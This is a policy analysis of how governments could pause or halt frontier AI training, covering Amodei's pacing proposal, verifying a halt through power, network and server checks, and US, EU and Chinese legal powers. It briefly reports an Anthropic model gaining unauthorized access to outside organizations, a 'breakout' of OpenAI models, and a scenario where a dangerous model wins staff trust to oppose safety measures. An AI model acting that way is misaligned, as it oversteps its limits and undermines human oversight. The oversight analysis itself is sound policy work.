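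### What Amodei's proposal would require

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace AI progress in general. Amodei still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but his plan would let the government block training or releases. It also includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model much stronger than its predecessors helps develop the next one (AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026)).

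The table gives a rough list of what the state would need for the most demanding parts.

| Part | Staff | Access | Technical tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies | A team for each developer; officials who can understand its reports | Internal models, research logs and employees | A secure reporting line; records the company can't alter |
| Power to block risky training | Engineers who can judge a planned run; lawyers | Training plans in advance; data center records during the run | An inventory of chips; forecasts from smaller models; power and network meters |
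| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Testers and auditors | The new model as soon as it can do useful research; logs of its internal use | A test for "much stronger"; AI monitors that can recognize research work |

Placing six evaluators at each of five developers would alone take 30 people, more than CAISI's whole staff in late 2025. The government could rely on private evaluators such as METR, but it would still need its own experts to act on their findings.

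The wait could be the most useful part for emergency planning because it would guarantee some warning time. A prepared reserve could start testing within four days. Even an unprepared team doing unclassified work, which would need about six weeks to start, would have two and a half to seven weeks left. But training has no clear end, so if the wait began only when a company declared a model complete, the company could use an unfinished version for research. The law should start the wait when a model first reaches a set level of ability, so testers would need access during training.

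Anthropic has begun a voluntary version with a wait of only 14 days. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks (Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days grossly inadequate. On his optimistic assumption that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, while waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases because researchers could keep using the previous model.

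In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement. For that, the government would need ways to show China that American companies had stopped.

### Regulatory capture and the employees' letter

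White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves. In September, he had already dismissed fears about AI as a growing "panic" (CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The worry about capture is reasonable because audits and embedded evaluators cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one, and Anthropic would strongly influence tests based on its own practices.

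The charge fits the waiting period less well, because the wait would often apply first to whichever company was ahead. Karpf shares Sacks's distrust of Amodei's motives and points out that Amodei's concern did not lead him to delay Anthropic's stock market launch. But Karpf concludes that the industry can't restrain itself, which is an argument for stronger government enforcement. A government with its own experts would also be harder for the companies to capture, because it wouldn't have to ask them which models are dangerous.

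Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described little enthusiasm for this plan outside Anthropic. A day later, AIAIAI.FYI reported that leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had also called for limits. That doesn't necessarily mean they accept this plan.

The employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is more modest. Its 1,386 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that society may need more time, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone and the tools to slow everyone down don't exist. One signatory wanted the tools built "before we need them", and another warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

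### From a suspicion to a stopped job

The Institute for Security and Technology criticized an OpenAI policy plan for listing duties without explaining that they had to be carried out in order and had prerequisites. Halting a training run also requires certain steps to be completed first, in order.

Officials first have to know where the chips are. A training run on 100,000 chips, at roughly 1.5 kilowatts each including cooling, draws 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes. The local power company would almost certainly notice it. A run on 10,000 chips draws only 15 megawatts and could take up one corner of a large data center, so officials need to know who rents the machines inside each data center as well as where the data centers are.

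Up to three companies may control the same job:

- **The building's owner** controls the doors and the power supply. It can stop everything at the site but may not know what any machine is doing.
- **The cloud company** assigns machines to customers. It can see who is paying, how hard the chips are working and how much data moves between them, but usually not what the program does. It can suspend a developer's account, which would also cut off any public service the developer runs from that account.
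- **The developer** controls the code, the passwords and the model weights. It can stop one job and leave the rest running.

Google fills all three roles for much of its work, while other developers rent some or all of their computing power. Officials should usually ask the developer to stop the job. The cloud company should be ready to stop it if the developer refuses or has lost control of its own systems.

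The estimated delays below assume that officials can't simply trust the developer. The prepared government has a register of large data centers, agreements with the cloud companies, draft orders and a trained inspection team.

| Step | Prepared | Unprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Find the data centers involved | 1 hour | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Identify the customer and the job | 2 to 6 hours | 3 to 10 days |
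| Obtain a legal order | 4 to 24 hours | 1 to 3 weeks |
| Get inspectors to the site | 1 day | 3 to 7 days |
| Save the model and stop the job | 1 hour | 1 to 2 days |
| Make a first check that it has stopped | 1 to 2 days | 2 to 4 weeks |

If each step must wait for the previous one, the prepared government takes two to five days and the unprepared one takes 5 to 13 weeks. An unprepared government could therefore use up an eight-week warning before it knew whether its order had worked.

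A cooperative developer could stop a training run within hours of a phone call. Altman said that the July breakout of OpenAI's models forced the company to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI could do this quickly because it controlled everything it had to switch off. But a government relying on such a pause has only the developer's word that training has stopped.

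### Confirming that the work has stopped

The easiest evidence to collect is electricity use. If a cluster was drawing 150 megawatts for training and the chips go idle, the load should fall sharply. But a developer will probably want to use the chips to serve customers during the halt, which would keep the load high.

Network traffic is more informative, because training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, while a copy that answers customers' questions may need only a few dozen. Inspectors could ask the cloud company to disconnect the fast links between groups of machines. Customers would still get answers, but a large training run would become very slow or impossible. This would not stop smaller experiments, which are an important part of AI research.

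Inspectors can also examine a random sample of servers. Suppose a developer has 12,500 servers and secretly uses 1% of them, or 125, for forbidden work. If inspectors check 300 at random, the probability that they miss all 125 is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%. This works only if the developer can't move the work to servers that aren't being checked, so inspectors have to choose the servers without notice and read the machines' records directly.

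None of these methods detects machines that inspectors don't know about. To detect those, inspectors need to compare the developer's purchases and rental contracts with the chips they have seen. If a company has paid for 500,000 chips and inspectors can account for only 480,000, the missing 20,000 could be enough to train a frontier model elsewhere.

The saved weights also need protection. Inspectors can record a digital fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the code still matches when the halt ends, this copy has not changed, though other copies may exist.

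Employees may know things the meters can't show, so inspectors should interview engineers separately and offer them a confidential way to report violations. But inspectors shouldn't rely on employees alone. In the loss-of-control scenario by Wasil and colleagues, the dangerous model wins the trust of many staff and helps its allies argue against stronger safety measures. For the same reason, inspectors shouldn't let the developer's own models do the checking.

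The cryptography pause would be much harder to confirm than a halt to training. A researcher can ask a model about mathematics on the same servers that answer ordinary questions, without causing unusual power use or network traffic. Inspectors would have to search the logs of internal use, probably with an AI monitor, and decide which mathematics counts as code-breaking. They could more easily detect an attempt to break encryption that used a huge amount of computing power. Much of Amodei's waiting period would be similarly hard to confirm, because it also depends on what a company uses a model for.

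### Agreements in advance and emergency orders

An agreement signed in advance mainly saves time in finding the computing job and checking that it has stopped. The developer and the cloud company can decide whom to call, which records to keep and how to stop one customer's work without disturbing others, and they can practice on a small, harmless job. But such an agreement, like the voluntary testing agreements, depends on the developer's cooperation.

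Emergency orders apply even to unwilling companies, but American law limits them. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled that workplace safety inspectors generally need a warrant if a business refuses them entry. The rule has exceptions for emergencies and closely regulated industries, but a court might not apply either to AI development. Federal law also restricts what customer information cloud companies may voluntarily give the government. It makes an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury, but a speedup in AI research might not clearly qualify.

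A president acting without Congress would have an even weaker legal position. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. A government that halted a training run in the same way might keep it stopped throughout an eight-week warning period before losing in court, or a judge might suspend the order within days. A request to stop research on a subject also raises free speech problems, especially if it extends to publishing mathematics.

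As with access to models, a short law backed by agreements would probably work best. The law should specify the trigger, let a judge approve a short halt within hours, and require cloud companies to keep basic records of very large computing jobs. The NSA apparently managed without such a law in the cryptography case, but its leverage may have depended partly on the memory of the June order against Anthropic.

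### Harm to other customers and misuse of the power

Cutting the power to a shared data center hurts people who have nothing to do with the danger. If 60,000 of a site's 100,000 chips are training the suspect model and 40,000 are serving hospitals, banks and other businesses, a power cut stops all of them. Stopping only the training job spares the other customers and lets engineers save the model first. Officials should therefore cut the power only if the developer and the cloud company have both lost control. Inspectors should also not see other customers' data, and cloud companies can prepare for this by keeping each customer's records separate.

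Even a precise halt would cost the developer money. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 60,000 chips idle for 90 days would cost about $260 million. The developer could recover some of this by using the chips to serve its customers, as long as inspectors can distinguish that work from the halted research. A law should settle in advance whether the government pays for the rest if the alarm proves false.

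A government that can halt any developer's work within days could also use that ability as a threat. When the Pentagon had a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to resist similar pressure (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). An official in such a dispute would have much more leverage if he could stop the company's next training run.

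Secrecy makes abuse harder to notice. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models without explaining why. He compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime, though he thinks its handling of the encryption problem was smart. The NSA has a conflict of interest in cryptography because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Seeing new weaknesses first could help it exploit them before anyone fixes them, though its public warning in December is evidence that it did not do so in this case.

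A few rules would reduce the danger without slowing a genuine response much. An order could expire after 14 days unless a judge renewed it, and the rules could bar the official who requested it from negotiating contracts with the same company. Officials would have to give their evidence immediately to the judge and congressional committees, and publish a summary when the halt ended. Inspectors should report directly to the judge, so that officials can't prolong a halt by hiding evidence that the model is safe.

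## Emergency powers in European and Chinese law

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a law written specifically to let officials keep a dangerous AI model off the market. The EU has hardly used this power, and its cybersecurity agency spent months in 2026 trying to get access to one American model. China also controls AI models before release, but outsiders know much less about how well it could respond to an emergency.

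### The Commission's powers over developers

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Developers have had to follow them since August 2025, but the Commission only gained the power to investigate, order changes and impose fines on August 2, 2026 (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), but did not delay the Commission's new powers over general-purpose models.

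Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks (those of large-scale harm, such as loss of control). They must also notify the European Commission when they know they are developing such a model, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. This could give officials earlier notice than the American executive order, whose 30-day period ends at a model's release and which applies only to companies that volunteer.

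The table lists the Commission's main powers.

| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information (Article 91) | With any developer of a general-purpose model |
| Evaluate a model (Article 92) | If the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Require a developer to reduce a risk (Article 93) | If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk |
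| Require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
| Order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market | If there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the act |

The act calls several of these orders "requests", but a developer that refuses one can face a fine. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. A fine can deter a company, but it would come too late to stop a fast-moving emergency, because the developer gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

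The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given it reason for concern, so the Commission first needs testers and access to the model. The article doesn't require an evaluation before the Commission orders a model withdrawn, so in an emergency, officials without testers might find it legally easier to order a withdrawal than a more precise fix.

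A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can warn the AI Office about a model by issuing a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90* requires the panel to give its reasons and describe the facts. At least a simple majority of members must support an alert (Springlex (2025)), which means 31 votes on a full panel. Collecting these votes could take days, but the Commission can also investigate without an alert.

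The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) added detailed procedures in July. Officials can ask for a model's weights, the servers that run it and every level of access the developer's own employees have. They can make the developer turn off logging so that the developer can't see their questions. They can also keep a list of independent experts and appoint testers from it without a new selection process. As written, these procedures cover much of what an emergency access agreement would need.

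### Models that have not been released

The AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market. This lets laboratories experiment without satisfying a regulator each time, but it may also leave some of the most dangerous situations outside the Act.

The exemption is now central to the first big enforcement cases, which concern the July breakout of OpenAI's models and a similar incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Lawyers told reporters that the exemption puts testing beyond the act's reach. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews article cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's questions cover security, outside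 evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The Commission maintains that its existing rules are sufficient (Soares 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). It has a plausible argument. The EU's code of practice, which most of the relevant developers have signed, calls for evaluations at set points during development, and the Commission could argue that a company with poor control over its tests isn't properly managing the risks of the models it sells. This is harder to argue for a model the company never intends to sell.

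Automated AI research could involve that kind of model. Even if the Commission withdrew a model from the European market, its developer could keep using it for research in California. The act therefore clearly allows the Commission to restrict a model's release, the fourth step on the ladder. It is doubtful whether the act also allows the Commission to restrict internal use or halt training.

### The AI Office's staff, computers and access

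Christoph said the unit that supervises the most advanced models was small and qualified independent evaluators were even scarcer. He cited a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, that the EU should have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Britain's AISI already has more than 100 technical staff. The scientific panel adds expertise, but it had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026)).

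Less is publicly known about the office's testing contracts and computing power. The July regulation partly removes the need for publicly owned computers, because the Commission can require a developer to provide access at a given speed and volume. This works only while the developer's servers are available to Europeans. In June, the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off customers worldwide, and a European evaluation running on Anthropic's servers would probably have stopped too.

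Access to Anthropic's Mythos models was a practical test of European capacity:

- **April:** Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was talking to Anthropic about Mythos but could not test it directly (The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*).
- **May:** Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask for access (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)).
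- **July 1:** The Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had not yet led to "effective access" after the American export order (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)).
- **September 10:** ENISA had Mythos 5, three months after Anthropic's selected partners (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)).

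The negotiations took five months, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). That is more than twice the eight-week warning in the earlier example. By September, ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But ENISA works on cybersecurity, and its access doesn't mean the AI Office could study how well either model automates AI research.

Before August, a Commission spokesman had said that the new enforcement powers would secure access to Mythos "if needed" (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). There is no public sign that the Commission used them to do so. Using them might have led to a dispute over whether Mythos 5 was on the European market, because Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. If a developer withholds its most dangerous model from Europe, the AI Office might therefore lack power over it.

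The office started enforcement cautiously. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers only when talking is not enough. By early December, it had apparently not forced a developer to provide access to a model or withdraw one.

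Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access is necessary but not sufficient, because developers still decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. She wants a public classification of these choices so that officials can see and compare them. In an emergency, testers could use it to quickly find what a developer had not checked.

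### China's registration system and emergency plans

Since August 2023, China's internet regulator has required developers to register public AI services that could influence opinion or mobilize people, and to pass a security assessment before release. The assessment covers matters such as discrimination, reliability and whether a model upholds "core socialist values". A technical standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks to check, but most concern content and service quality rather than catastrophes.

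Other documents do cover catastrophes. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and China's computer emergency response team, CNCERT, published in 2024, includes weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control among its risks. The 2025 update made preventing loss of control a governing principle, but the framework is not binding. In February 2025, the national emergency plan also listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers that need monitoring and prevention.

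The closest thing to a Chinese AI emergency playbook is a September 2025 guide for AI service providers. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and follows the four phases of China's general emergency law: preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. Under the guide, providers should automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly when they find a problem, and review their response afterward.

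Chinese regulators had a small practical test in early 2026, when many companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. CNCERT warned that the agent could misunderstand instructions and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators moved quickly to restrict it at state-owned companies and government agencies. Because the state already controlled these organizations, the episode is only weak evidence of how fast regulators could stop a private developer's training run.

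The main English-language analysis of these measures is *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (November 2025), revised in June 2026 as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. James Zhang, Miles Kodama and their colleagues propose that China register a frontier model only if it passes tests for dangerous abilities and its developer has a frontier safety policy. The policy would have to set several thresholds above the model's current abilities and specify what the developer will do when the model reaches each one.

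This would be a fairly small change, since developers already submit documents and test results. An early draft of the technical standard even told them to pay attention to self-replication, malware and biological or chemical weapons. The proposal also seems better than relying on promises, since three Chinese companies committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so. A survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

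Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that safety policies work mainly for dangers that people can predict and measure, and that they depend on good tests and honest companies. They also acknowledge that the policies cover preparation and monitoring much better than response and recovery. For response and recovery, they suggest that cloud companies could cut off the computers a runaway model needs, and that developers could call on outside experts vetted in advance. They do not estimate how many experts China would need or how long the experts would take to arrive.

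Because the registry controls public release, a developer could use an unregistered model internally to automate research on the next one. The Chinese state might well order the developer to stop anyway, but officials would first have to find out about the work.

### Authority and capacity compared

The ratings below are rough judgments about an emergency involving a frontier model. Britain appears as a contrast.

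| Jurisdiction | Legal authority | Practical capacity | Where the evidence is thin |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Medium: export controls worked in June, but on weak legal ground; testing is mostly voluntary | Highest, but scattered among agencies | Classified plans and the secret testing framework |
| European Union | High over release; doubtful over internal research | Low to medium | Technical staff, testing contracts and reserved computing power |
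| China | High over public release; probably high in practice over companies | Unclear | Almost everything about staff, facilities and access to unreleased models |
| Britain | Low: AISI can't compel access | High for testing | How it would contain a dangerous model |

The United States leads in capacity partly because the leading developers are American companies and CAISI already tests some of their unreleased models. Even if Europe hired as many testers, it could still have to wait for the US government, as Britain did in September.

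China's rating for capacity is the least certain. A government-affiliated institute tested 15 Chinese models that write code and judged two to be high risk, so the state has access to some testing expertise. But those tests don't show whether the state could judge a secret model's effect on AI research. Published Chinese rules are a poor guide to how quickly officials would act, because officials may rely on informal pressure that never appears in regulations.

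### Whether the law should come first

The best argument for passing a law first is that it creates duties and gives officials a reason to ask for money. The AI Act required the Commission to write procedures for evaluations, and the Commission says it also built the structures and skills it needed before August 2026. Companies had a year to get used to the rules before fines could begin. CAISI's voluntary agreements create no comparable duty to fund the center.

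A law also makes the response more predictable. Anthropic did not learn that an export rule could apply to a chatbot until the order arrived in June. A developer in Europe can read in advance what officials may demand, what they must justify and how a court can review a fine.

Critics can reply that a legal duty doesn't guarantee enough staff, and that untested powers may fail when officials need them. If the Commission ordered a withdrawal for the first time during an emergency, it might have to defend its reading of the law while its testers were still learning to use the developer's systems. The Commission's enforcement of an earlier EU law on large online platforms is somewhat reassuring. It opened proceedings against X within months of that law's main duties taking effect, although none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Months would be too slow for an AI emergency,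 but routine cases would give officials practice.

Europe was probably right to write the law early, since legislation takes years and a clear power is useful even to a small office. The Commission should start using its power to evaluate models before an emergency occurs. It could start with a model already on sale, ask for employee-level access with logging turned off, and measure how long the developer takes to provide it. If OpenAI or Anthropic challenges its requests, it should also seek a court ruling on the research exemption. If it loses, lawmakers would at least have time to change the act.
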